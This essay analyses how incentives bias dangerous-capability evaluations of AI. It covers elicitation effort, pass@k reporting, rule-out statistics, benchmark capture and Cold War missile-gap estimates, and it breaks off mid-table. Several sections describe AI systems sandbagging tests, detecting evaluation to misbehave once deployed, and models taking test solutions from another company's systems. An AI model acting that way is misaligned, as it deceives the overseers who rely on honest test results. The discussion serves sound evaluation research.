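# How the incentives of evaluators and their principals bias assessments of dangerous AI capabilities

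## Who commissions capability tests, who runs them, and what each stands to gain

A dangerous-capability assessment is an estimate of whether an AI system can do, or help people do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a company's network or making a pathogen. It combines test results with someone's judgement about what they mean. Companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models run these assessments around the time of release, and several have published safety frameworks with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company says it will apply stronger safeguards. A finding of "dangerous" can delay a product and oblige its maker to pay for protections, while "not dangerous" lets the launch go ahead. This raises the question of how much the finding depends on the system and how much on the people who commissioned and ran the assessment.

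The principal is the party that commissions, pays for or acts on an assessment. The evaluator makes the assessment. Incentive bias is the difference between that assessment and the one a disinterested evaluator with the same access and resources would have made.

The principal is usually the developer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret it. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a handful of outside groups also test models. Most outside testing, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, has gone through an API, a software connection for sending prompts and receiving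 answers. That has begun to change. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started work with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the terms but judges them weaker than what OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. Illinois will require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, but the developer will still hire the auditor.

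### One assessment from start to finish

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, gives the fullest public description of the procedure in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. Every step involves a choice that can change the result without anyone making a false statement.

Assessors start by specifying who might do what harm, and by what route. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from a Washington think tank, describes each actor as being on a ladder, with the harm as a gate further up. Some rungs are already in place, such as money, training or a laboratory, and AI adds more. A model that leaves a novice far below the gate may add enough rungs for a trained team with a laboratory to reach it. An assessor who chooses to test for novices has therefore partly determined the result before running any tests.

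The choice of task also matters a great deal, because assessors can't ask volunteers to make a real pathogen and have to use stand-ins. Two studies of uplift (how much better people do with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have) illustrate this, and a principal could commission either kind in good faith. One, cited by CSIS, found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, found that AI made no significant difference to whether people completed a multistage procedure.

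Elicitation is the work of bringing out a model's best performance through prompting, tools, further training and repeated attempts. Part of it is setting the number of tokens (fragments of text) that a model may use before the tester stops it, which looks like a technical detail but can greatly change the result. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of cyber task, in the time a skilled human would need, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the current frontier, that length rose from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours when the testers raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task.

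Assessors have to decide what counts as harmful. A strict judge who flags borderline answers will find a higher rate of harm than a lenient one, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) includes this effect in its mathematics. Assessors also have to decide whether completing half of an attack earns half a mark or none.

Next, the assessor compares the score with a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum suggests human expert performance as a natural threshold in biology. By that standard, if a novice using the model does much worse than an expert, lack of expertise is still a barrier. But the experts' performance also has to be measured, and it depends on the test conditions. A model that falls short of experts who had a week, a search engine and a bonus for correct answers may match or beat the same experts when they have an hour and no reference materials.

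Interpreting the results leaves even more room for bias. Leicht's essay *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, describes a "rabbit-duck problem". When a model does something alarming under particular conditions, worried readers focus on the act and unworried readers focus on the conditions, though neither group has the facts wrong.

The last choice, at publication, is which results to feature. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) recounts that Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing Llama 4. The best of many noisy scores tends to be above their average, even if every variant is equally good. That leaderboard was a contest for prestige and had nothing to do with danger, but the same effect applies to tests of dangerous capabilities.

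### Lower bounds and rule-out claims

A model that completes a task can do it, but a model that fails may also be able to. The prompt may have been poor, the tools missing or the budget too small, or the model may have refused or sandbagged (underperformed on purpose). For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. They give the example of a benchmark of software vulnerabilities on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer-overflow flaws, a common type of memory error. Another team then put the same model in a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and structures its work), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them with several.

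Under-elicitation, or testing with too little of this effort, is still a problem with much stronger models. AISI has a simulated corporate network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack from start to finish. No model completed the attack on a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have truthfully reported that no model completed it.

An evaluator who claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability (a rule-out claim) has to address every one of those alternative explanations, while demonstrating the capability takes only one success. Rare events are also statistically hard to rule out. If a model produces some harmful result once in 1,000 attempts, a tester who makes 1,000 attempts will still see nothing 37% of the time (0.999^1000), and needs about 3,000 attempts to bring that chance down to 5%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot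 Prove* argues that below a certain rate of harm, no realistic number of clean results can certify that the harm is absent. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise concluded that tests could not yet rule out a given harmful capability.

A success gives a lower bound on what a model can do in the test, which may be easier than real-world tasks. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated networks, AISI wrote only that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems, and added that real targets differ in ways that make them harder. The bound also fails if the answers had leaked into the training data or the model cheated. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems and took test solutions from them.

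Second, a rule-out claim can be narrower than "this model could never do it". For misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart accept that testers could in principle support the claim that no likely attacker would elicit the capability, provided the testers are better at elicitation than the attackers. They think current practice falls well short of that. A score that stops rising as the budget grows is better evidence than a single low score, though McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) warn in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a time limit or a cap on turns can produce a false plateau. Google DeepMind invited scrutiny of its case that a model was unable to scheme against its developer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers found "important gaps and shortcomings", which they attributed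 to the state of the field.

Someone who would welcome a low estimate of a model's capabilities can get one by stopping the tests early, which leaves little evidence of the missing effort. A high estimate requires a real success, but a person who would welcome one can choose an easy task.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is how readily it does it unprompted. CSIS notes that the two can differ, since a model may obediently help a criminal or break rules in an attempt to be useful. A report can mislead by using evidence about one to draw conclusions about the other. According to *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, measuring hazardous knowledge alone overstates risk, and measuring refusals alone understates it. A model may know the facts and refuse to share them, or it may refuse nearly everything and still give usable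 instructions on the few occasions when it answers.

A model's refusals offer little reassurance when the threat is a person willing to work around them, so the Frontier Model Forum describes testing versions of a model with reduced safety restrictions. When the threat is a model acting on its own, the risk depends mainly on its propensity, or what it tends to do. The common way to exaggerate propensity is to instruct a model to pursue a goal at any cost and then report its behavior as if it were unprompted. Leicht argues that the market for attention rewards this, because a headline about something a model does 1% of the time is almost as good as one about something it does half the time.

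### The same model at 20% and at 67%

Suppose a model solves a task on 20% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, it fails five in a row with probability 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so it solves the task at least once in five attempts about 67% of the time. With ten attempts, the figure is 89%. Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. It equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the success rate on a single attempt, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) sets out how to estimate it from a limited number of runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines both pass@k and the chance that all k attempts succeed, which for this model and five attempts is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%.

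All of these numbers are correct for the same model on the same task, and the right one to use depends on the threat. It is roughly the 67% for an attacker who can easily retry and can tell when an attempt has worked, and the 20% for one who gets a single chance before the defenders notice. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training models, recommends the one-attempt score for claims about reliability and the many-attempt score for claims about capability, and tells readers never to improve a result by switching between them without saying so.

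When the 20% is an average over many tasks, five attempts can raise it to at most 67%, and only if every task is equally hard for the model. If the model always solves one task in five and never solves the other four, its success rate after five attempts is still 20%. A reader who has only the average can't work out the five-attempt rate.

Evaluators in real assessments face the same choice between reporting an average and a best run. In an AISI study of models released up to February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack with 10 million tokens, while the best single run in the study completed 22. A later model has since completed all 32 steps, but evaluators still have to choose which result to report.

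### What each party might want

A developer's most obvious interest is in reassuring results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a structural conflict of interest in which safety teams are pressured to narrow their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. But developers can also gain from alarming results. A finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking also shows that it is very good at computing, and Leicht argues that companies have used such results to their advantage by choosing what to feature and whom to give access. A company might also want lawmakers to worry about the dangers it is equipped to manage. Leicht's piece is an argument without measurements, so it establishes only that companies have a motive.

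Evaluators have mixed motives. Striking findings bring press coverage, donors and a sense of mission, and Leicht points out that some of the funders behind prominent evaluators also pay for policy groups that campaign for more evaluation. Mild findings help evaluators keep their access to models. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing that access or receiving legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Fees from developers also encourage mild findings, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* uses the term "evaluator capture" for the risk that comes with depending financially on the companies being tested. Anthropic directly pays the consultancy Accenture, one of its evaluators, and runs a joint business group with it, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. METR,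 by contrast, is a nonprofit whose reputation depends on finding problems.

Governments want both growth and security. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presents the institute's findings as a way to unlock growth while keeping "trust and safety front and centre". In the United States, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* describes a president unwilling to impede an industry that is driving the stock market. A security agency in the same government may see a frightening result as a case for more money or wider powers.

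Knowing that an assessor has a stake is therefore not enough to infer whether their estimate is likely to be too high or too low. A high estimate doesn't prove bias either, since missing a real danger may do far more harm than raising a false alarm.

### How an interest reaches the estimate

Deliberate distortion is the simplest source of bias. It requires someone to knowingly report a less accurate number or hide a test run that went badly, and logs or a whistleblower can expose it.

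Motivated reasoning can bias an assessment even when nobody intends it to. An assessor who hopes for a low score will suspect a bug and look for it when the score is high, but will accept a low score without checking. Each check is sound, but the errors that survive all make the score too low. The Frontier Model Forum suggests preregistration as a remedy, with assessors writing down their protocol and scoring rules in advance so that nobody can go "fishing" or adjust the criteria later. It adds that preregistration may sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in a design only after they have started. That is true, but letting assessors change the design after they start also leaves room for motivated reasoning to influence those changes.

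Bias can enter through the selection of assessors. A principal can choose an evaluator whose honest views already suit it, and an evaluator can hire people who share its fears. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which is hostile to METR, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The disclosure doesn't show that any METR estimate is wrong. Such ties could make judgements more lenient, and hiring people who worry about AI could make them harsher. Punishing liars would not fix this problem, and preregistration would help little, because everyone involved may be reporting what they believe.

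A developer can also affect the result by limiting an assessor's time or access, even if the assessor has no stake in the outcome. Incentive bias is defined with access and resources held fixed, so it does not include this effect. Anyone comparing two estimates therefore has to check first whether the assessors could examine the same things.

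## Formal models of how incentives change a capability estimate

One line of arithmetic covers most of what an interested party can do to a test score:

measured score = true capability − shortfall + noise

True capability is the score the AI system would get if testers brought out its best performance. The shortfall is the part of that score they miss through under-elicitation. It is never negative, and it shrinks as testers put in more effort. Noise is chance variation that raises the score on some runs, lowers it on others and averages zero.

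### Effort sets the bias

Because the noise averages out, the expected score is below the true capability by exactly the shortfall caused by limited effort. Whoever decides how much effort goes into the evaluation therefore determines the size of the bias. When a developer limits an outside team's time, the developer is partly making that decision.

Even a disinterested assessor stops elicitation at some point, because effort costs money. Suppose each extra day of elicitation removes the same fraction of the remaining shortfall in the score, g, and an error of g points does damage of ½g². Suppose the cost of a day is such that a disinterested assessor stops when g² = 16, or g = 4. An assessor who has the same costs but gains w for every point by which the score falls stops when g² − wg = 16. If the assessor gains from a higher score instead, w is negative.

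| Stake per point | Shortfall at which the assessor stops | Incentive bias |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| 6, for a low score | 8 | −4 |
| 6, for a high score | 2 | +2 |
| 15, for a low score | 16 | −12 |
| 15, for a high score | 1 | +3 |

The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry would remain with different numbers. The shortfall can't go below zero, so an assessor who wants a high score can raise it by at most the 4 points that a disinterested assessor would miss. An assessor who wants a low score can lower it by much more. The two assessors who wanted high scores also came closer to the truth than the disinterested one, so an incentive can bias an estimate and still reduce its error. An assessor can push an estimate above the truth only by exploiting noise or choosing easier tasks.

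Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, derived a shortfall of this kind from assumptions about the tests themselves. They put danger on a single scale and order the tests by the level of danger each can detect. The estimate is the highest level that any test detects. A test aimed above the system's true level always fails, so there are no false positives and the estimate can only be too low. If the tests have a constant sensitivity k, the chance that the estimate comes out at or below some level y is exp(−k × (true level − y)), and the average estimate settles at about 1/k below the truth. A sensitivity of 2 leaves a shortfall of half a point, and a sensitivity of ½ leaves one of 2 points. (The paper calls this bias positive, although its formula, expected estimate minus truth, makes it negative.)

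Their illustrations also show that detection depends heavily on which danger levels the tests cover. A system gains one point of danger per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with the danger threshold at 5. When the more sensitive of two sets of tests detects the crossing, it does so half a step late on average. The other set has a quarter of the sensitivity and averages 1.5 steps late when it detects the crossing, which it misses just under 10% of the time. If testing thins out above level 6, the weaker set misses the crossing 40% of the time. If the threshold then moves up into the thinly tested range, both sets miss it more than 80% of the time. A principal who chooses the threshold and also pays for the tests could therefore make an alarm unlikely without altering any test results.

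Bova and colleagues also simulate competition between developers. Following earlier theory about technology races, they assume that companies spend less on new tests as the rewards for an early launch grow. The simulation then produces a shortfall that widens suddenly just past the threshold. Because the drop in spending is assumed, the simulation isn't evidence that it happens. Their list of barriers to good testing includes motivated reasoning, in which a company dismisses early warnings as false positives and designs new tests to justify the dismissal, but they give no equation for it. Their model also has no false positives, so it can't represent an assessor who finds danger that isn't there.

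The sensitivity k is the part that someone could measure. The paper concludes that published tests by METR and Apollo Research, another evaluation group, don't reveal k. But testers could estimate it by taking systems that later, better elicitation has shown to have a capability, rerunning the original tests on them, and counting how often those tests detect the capability.

### The best method and the best run

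Testers often try several elicitation methods and report the best method's score, which brings the estimate closer to the model's true capability. They may also run one method several times and report the best run, which inflates the estimate. The two practices look the same on a score sheet.

Suppose a system's true score is 50 and there is no noise. Three prompting methods that fall short by 20, 12 and 3 points give scores of 30, 38 and 47. The highest score is the most accurate, and no other method could raise it above 50. Now suppose the method is perfect but the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. The expected highest of five runs is about 55.8, and the expected lowest is about 44.2. Two people with the same five results can therefore report numbers that are typically 11.6 points apart without fabricating anything, if one reports the highest and the other the lowest. The average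 of the five runs has an expected value of 50 and a standard error of about 2.2.

This matters most near a threshold. If the threshold is 53 and the true score is 50, at least one of five runs will exceed the threshold about 80% of the time. If the true score is 53 and the threshold is 50, at least one run will fall below the threshold equally often. A rule such as "the system crosses the threshold if its score exceeds 50" is incomplete unless it specifies which score to use.

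*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* gives a general formula for the expected best of N runs, μ + σ√(2 ln N), where μ is the true average and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The formula is an approximation for large N. For five runs it gives 59.0, which overstates the inflation by more than 3 points.

Both kinds of selection can happen at once. If the best available method still falls 6 points short of the true capability of 50, its average score is 44, and the best of five runs comes out at about 49.8. This is close to 50 only because the two errors nearly cancel. A cleaner procedure is to choose the method using one batch of runs, then report its average score on a new batch. A real success, such as a working exploit, still counts however many attempts it took. Inflation arises when luck contributes to the score and someone presents the luckiest result as typical.

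Companies can exploit the same luck by submitting repeatedly. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) models a regulator whose test passes a fixed share of systems that should fail, and companies that know this share. The companies train and submit bad or borderline systems whenever the chance of a lucky pass is worth the cost. If the share is 5%, a submission is profitable on average when approval is worth more than 20 times what the submission costs. A company that makes 20 independent submissions of bad systems has a 64% chance of getting at least one approved. These results assume that the company weighs expected gains against costs and that the test treats each submission as new. A regulator could check whether companies behave this way from its own log of submissions, if the log includes failures.

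### Cautious decisions and inflated estimates

Outsiders can mistake a cautious decision for a high estimate, or the reverse. Suppose that a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and missing a dangerous capability does 20. If the capability is present with probability p, the expected harm is 20p from ignoring the risk and 1 − p from acting on it. Acting does less expected harm whenever p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Under those assumptions, a government that delays a launch over a 5% chance of disaster is behaving sensibly. An assessor who believes the chance is 5% but writes "probable" misleads readers, who will take the word to mean more likely than not.

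Exaggerating an estimate to be safe can count the harm of a missed danger twice, because the reader may already be allowing for it. Suppose the honest figure is 1% and the assessor reports 10% to be careful. A decision-maker who applies the 20-to-1 weighting of a missed danger against a needless delay will delay the launch at 10%, but would have let it go ahead at 1%. Another reader, who weighs the two harms differently, can't undo the adjustment without knowing that the assessor made it.

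The practical test for bias is to have assessors record a probability separately from their recommendation. Over many assessments, roughly one in 20 of the claims they rated 5% likely should turn out to be true. A word like "concerning" can't be checked this way. The test works slowly for dangerous capabilities because many of the questions never get a clear answer. An unbiased assessor may also give a high probability because they have good reason to think that a system hides its abilities.

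### How much a clean result can prove

Someone who wants to report a low probability of danger needs evidence against it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates how much evidence a given test can supply. Its central concept is the "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which a single result can change the odds of danger under a fixed testing budget.

The calculation compares two hypotheses about how often a system produces harmful output. Under the worrying one, the rate is p, and under the acceptable one it is half that. If a tester sends n prompts and sees no harm, the odds of the worrying hypothesis change by a factor of

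((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the worrying rate is 1 in 1,000, a clean result on all 520 multiplies the odds by 0.77, so a reader who started at 50% should move only to about 44%. One harmful output would multiply the odds by 1.54 and move the same reader to about 61%.

If the worrying rate is 1 in 100, the clean result multiplies the odds by 0.07, and the reader's probability for the worrying hypothesis drops from 50% to about 7%. Even one harmful output among the 520 would then be evidence in the system's favour, because the worrying hypothesis predicts about five. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a common harm but almost no evidence against a rare one. An assessor who wants to reassure people can define "worrying" as 1 in 100 and report a true and impressive number. The finding "no harmful outputs in 520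 attempts" is the same whether the worrying rate is set high or low.

How much evidence a reader needs depends on how much worse they consider an unsafe release than a needless delay. If they start with a 50% probability that the model is unsafe and consider an unsafe release 100 times as bad, a clean result has to cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts without a worrying response when the rate of such responses is 1 in 100, 9,204 when it is 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 when it is 1 in 10,000. If they consider an unsafe release 20 times as bad, the number for a rate of 1 in 1,000 falls to about 6,000.

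Adding prompts is an inefficient way to strengthen the evidence. A test is more informative when its results differ more between dangerous and acceptable systems. In a hypothetical example, a red-team campaign, in which skilled people adapt their attacks as they go, succeeds against 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then cuts the odds of danger by a factor of nine. By the paper's estimate, a fixed list would need roughly 4,400 prompts to supply as much evidence about a 1-in-1,000 harm. If the campaign instead succeeded against 85% of acceptable systems, one failure would cut the odds by only about a third. To measure the success rate against dangerous systems, testers need a reference system that they know to be dangerous. According to the paper, laboratories often build such systems but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

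Evaluators can also bias an estimate through what they count as a trial. An expert who sends 100 probes, each shaped by the last answer, has run one campaign, not 100 independent trials. The paper identifies counting such probes as separate trials as the most likely way to misuse its method in the evaluator's favour. Fixed prompt lists have a milder version of the same problem because many of their prompts come from a few templates. If each template yields 25 prompts and the correlation within a template is 0.1, AdvBench's 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

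This model derives what an honest assessor may claim, assuming independent trials and fixed rates. It does not represent anyone's interests, so incentives come in through the choices it leaves open, which are what rate counts as worrying, what counts as one trial, and which reference system to use. Whether assessors make these choices in their own favour has to be judged from disclosures, which so far make it hard to tell. In nine public documents on frontier systems, the paper found only one measure reported with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact number of trials.

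### Influence over what the test contains

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, add a bias term to the basic equation. A system's benchmark score is

s = q + ξ + ε/B

where q is its true quality, ξ is a systematic bias, ε is noise and B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its items distinguish the leading systems. Greater validity shrinks the noise and leaves ξ alone. Suppose ξ is 8 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Raising B from 1 to 4 cuts the noise to 2.5 points, and readers get a much more precise number that is still 8 points off.

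Esposito and Zhang's proposition on capture concerns a company that tries to influence the benchmark's design. Each item has a starting weight, which the company can shift by λ × ℓ × a, where ℓ is the company's effort, λ is how open the design process is to influence, and a represents whether the item suits the company. The company benefits from a higher score, but effort reduces its net benefit. They conclude that its incentive to interfere grows with λ and with the stakes attached to the score. If weights can only be one or zero, the same equation describes which items get into the test, and they think this is the more common form of capture.

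The weights given to different kinds of questions can change a test score substantially. Suppose a system answers 90% of questions about standard laboratory methods and 30% of questions about what to do when an experiment fails. With equal weights it scores 60%. A test that gives 80% of the weight to the standard methods puts it at 78%, and one that gives 80% to troubleshooting puts it at 42%. The developer would prefer 78% on a leaderboard, but might prefer 42% on a danger test with a threshold at 50%, and could defend that choice by arguing that real attackers struggle with troubleshooting. That argument may well be correct, which makes this sort of bias hard to establish.

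The proposition assumes that changing the item weights can raise the expected score, which gives the company its motive. This assumption is very plausible, but the paper's equations don't derive it, because in them the weights affect B, and B affects only the noise. The paper's data don't test it either. They cover what a hiring platform pays more than 1,000 professionals for AI training and evaluation work. Workers on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium 28 percentage points above that of workers on the easiest quarter, which supports a different part of the argument, that difficult test items are expensive to make.

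The expense matters because, according to another of the paper's propositions, a private benchmark maker keeps only part of the value that a good benchmark creates. If it keeps a fifth, it stops investing once an extra dollar of work produces less than five dollars of public benefit. Tests for dangerous capabilities could therefore be poor even if nobody wants them to be. To check the capture proposition, researchers could compare the items in a benchmark before and after a law or company policy attached consequences to its scores. If Esposito and Zhang are right, the mix of items should shift towards whatever suits the companies that influence the design, and the shift should be larger where those companies have more influence.

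Keeping the test items secret is one possible defence. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models it as a game between a developer that wants a high score and an evaluator that wants whatever is best for society. The evaluator knows only some of the tasks that matter. If it publishes a fixed test, the developer trains for that test, and there is always some set of socially important tasks for which that training is the wrong preparation. If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a private set, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks might come up. The loss to society is then at most 4 × B × TV, where B is the range of possible scores (not the validity in the previous equation) and TV, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far the developer's guesses about the test are from the tasks that matter.

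That bound is loose, since it allows a loss as large as the whole range of scores once TV exceeds 0.25. The benefit of secrecy also shrinks as the developer sees more tasks. In a repeated version of the model, where the developer starts with accurate beliefs about what matters, the bound after the developer has seen m tasks is 4 × B × m / (m + F), where F is the number of tasks in existence. This bound guarantees nothing once m reaches a third of F. Truong and colleagues show that an evaluator can recover the benefit by continually adding new kinds of task, but not by drawing fresh questions from the same distribution.

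This model assumes that the evaluator is benevolent and that only the developer has an agenda, which is to score well. On a test for dangerous capabilities, the developer may instead want to score badly. Secret test items would then prevent it from training a system to fail those specific items, but would not prevent it from putting little effort into elicitation.

### When the AI system is the strategic party

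Some models leave out human incentives and assume that the AI being tested manipulates its own score. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a simple game in which an evaluator tests one copy of an AI and, if satisfied, deploys another. If the test is well designed, the AI can't tell whether it is being tested or has been deployed. Suppose the evaluator deploys the AI whenever the first copy behaves, and the AI gains only by misbehaving after deployment. An AI that can't recognise the test has to use the same strategy in both situations. Its best strategy is to misbehave half the time, which gives it a 25% chance of passing the test and then misbehaving. An AI that recognises the test can do this every time.

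Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, gives a formula for the size of the resulting shortfall. The strategic agent in his proposition is again the AI system, and neither the developer nor the evaluator. It knows its own capability, cannot score above it, and chooses how well to perform. Deliberately scoring g points too low costs it ½g², and a high score makes its deployment less likely. Its best score is

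capability − δ × B × ω × ν

or zero, if that comes out negative. B is now the value the system places on deployment, and δ is how much it cares about the future. The probability that the score reaches those who decide is ω, and ν is how much each revealed point reduces the chance of deployment. If the product of the four is 10, a system that could score 50 scores 40. If only half of scores reach the decision-makers, it scores 45.

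This is the elicitation example from earlier with free effort, in which case the shortfall equals the stake. Better instruments wouldn't help, because in Tian's set-up the test already measures performance perfectly and the shortfall comes from what people do with the result. The shortfall disappears when ω is zero, but then nobody is using the score. It is the same number of points for every system that scores above zero, so these systems stay in the right order, and an evaluator who somehow knew the four quantities could add the missing points back.

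Whether incentives raise or lower a capability estimate depends on what a high score leads to. In another of Tian's examples, two systems compete for one deployment, and the better performer is more likely to get it, so each puts in more effort as the value of deployment rises. The sandbagging formula may also apply by analogy to a developer that wants to launch and controls the elicitation, because the developer faces much the same trade-off as the system, but Tian does not prove any result about developers.

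He assumes, but does not show, that systems want deployment, understand the rules and make trade-offs in the way the formula describes. The formula predicts that the shortfall in a system's score grows in proportion to the stated consequences of a high score, and that it is the same number of points for more and less capable systems. Experimenters could test this by keeping the tasks fixed and varying what they tell systems about those consequences. If the shortfall were a fixed percentage instead, the formula would be wrong even if the systems were sandbagging.

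### A simulated evaluator that charges for submissions

Unlike the models so far, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* gives the evaluator a financial interest of its own. It simulates six fictional AI companies, a regulator, funders, news media, consumers and an evaluator that turns into a business. Companies can pay the evaluator to let them submit several versions of a system and have the best result count. They can also pay for early information about how new benchmarks will score them. Some companies have rich parent companies that help with the fees.

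The researchers ran two versions of the simulation, each lasting 40 rounds. In the first, which they ran 30 times, the companies followed fixed rules. In the second, a language model played the companies, regulator and funders, and the researchers compared only two matched pairs of runs, with and without the paid evaluator. The main outcome was market concentration, measured as the sum of squared market shares, which ranges from near 0 to 1. With the paid evaluator, concentration rose by 0.041 under the fixed rules, but chance could easily explain the increase (p ≈ 0.20). It fell by 0.029 in the language-model runs.

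The gap between published scores and how well the systems served their users is the result closest to a biased estimate. It widened by 0.011 in one language-model pair and 0.008 in the other. The company that gained the most market share, about 8 percentage points, also cut the share of its budget spent on safety. The paper acknowledges that two runs can establish little, and it treats the disagreement over concentration as something to investigate.

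The simulation's design is a reason for caution, as well as its small sample. It publishes each company's highest score to date, so extra submissions raise scores almost by construction. The researchers also removed the usual delay in reporting scores, which gives the effect as much room as possible to appear, and set the value of early access high enough for the effect to stand out from the noise in the fixed-rule runs. The evaluator earns money from the companies by selling them more chances, but it scores everyone with the same formula and never adjusts a result in a company's favour. The simulation therefore models paid access, and much of the effect comes from selection among runs. It provides little evidence on whether a paid assessor's judgement drifts towards the client. Experiments on paid auditors in other fields address that question more directly.

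It also simulates only leaderboards, leaving out the internal capability tests on which companies base their safety decisions. Researchers could check its prediction about leaderboard scores fairly easily by using fresh questions to rescore systems from leaderboards that sell extra submissions and systems from leaderboards that don't. If paid submissions inflate scores, the first group should lose more points.

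## Five intelligence estimates made under pressure, 1957 to 2002

Most disputes about what AI systems can do are still unresolved. Governments have been estimating their enemies' dangerous capabilities for much longer, and evidence from satellites, defectors and inspectors has since shown which estimates were wrong. Declassified files record who wanted which answer at the time.

Several of the cases below involve a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement that the American intelligence agencies prepare under one director. Agencies that disagree put their own view in a footnote. These footnotes are useful for studying incentives because they let us compare how agencies with different stakes answered the same question at the same time, with mostly the same evidence.

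Politicization means bending an intelligence judgement towards what a policymaker or an agency wants. Warner (2019), in *Politicization and Advantage*, distinguishes a top-down kind, in which policymakers press for a particular answer, from a bottom-up kind, in which analysts shade their work to suit their own views. He adds a third, in which opponents of a policy use intelligence, or the charge that someone has politicized it, to win an argument. People who allege bias may therefore have a stake too.

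### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and soon afterwards it launched the first artificial satellites. The White House and Congress wanted to know how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would have, and when. In December, American intelligence agencies judged that it could have 500 ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), an internal CIA history, gives the true number for mid-1961 as four.

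The Air Force had the most obvious stake. Fred Kaplan, a historian of nuclear strategy, said at a panel transcribed in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy* that a large Soviet force meant America needed more bombers and missiles, which made up the Air Force's budget. The Army and Navy competed with it for money, which gave them some reason to prefer low figures, although the Navy could also have cited a large Soviet force to argue for its missile submarines. The CIA had no weapons to buy. Democrats such as John F. Kennedy wanted to show that President Eisenhower had let the country fall behind, and Eisenhower's officials wanted to disprove it.

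The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing. John Prados, another historian on the panel, pointed out that Khrushchev also had a spy with access to the American estimates, so he could see how well the bluff was working.

The agencies made these forecasts of Soviet launchers ready for use:

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961, main estimate | Mid-1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, main estimate | Mid-1963, Air Force |
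|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | 250 |
| Later count | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The February 1960 and June 1961 rows, and the later counts, come from Parkinson and Potter. The main figure for August 1960 is the CIA's. *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, which the State Department has published, gives the mid-1963 forecasts in that row, and the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) gives the mid-1961 forecasts. The last forecast is from *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an estimate the State Department has also published. The Army and Navy made the most accurate forecasts in August 1960, with 50 for mid-1961 and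 200 for mid-1963.

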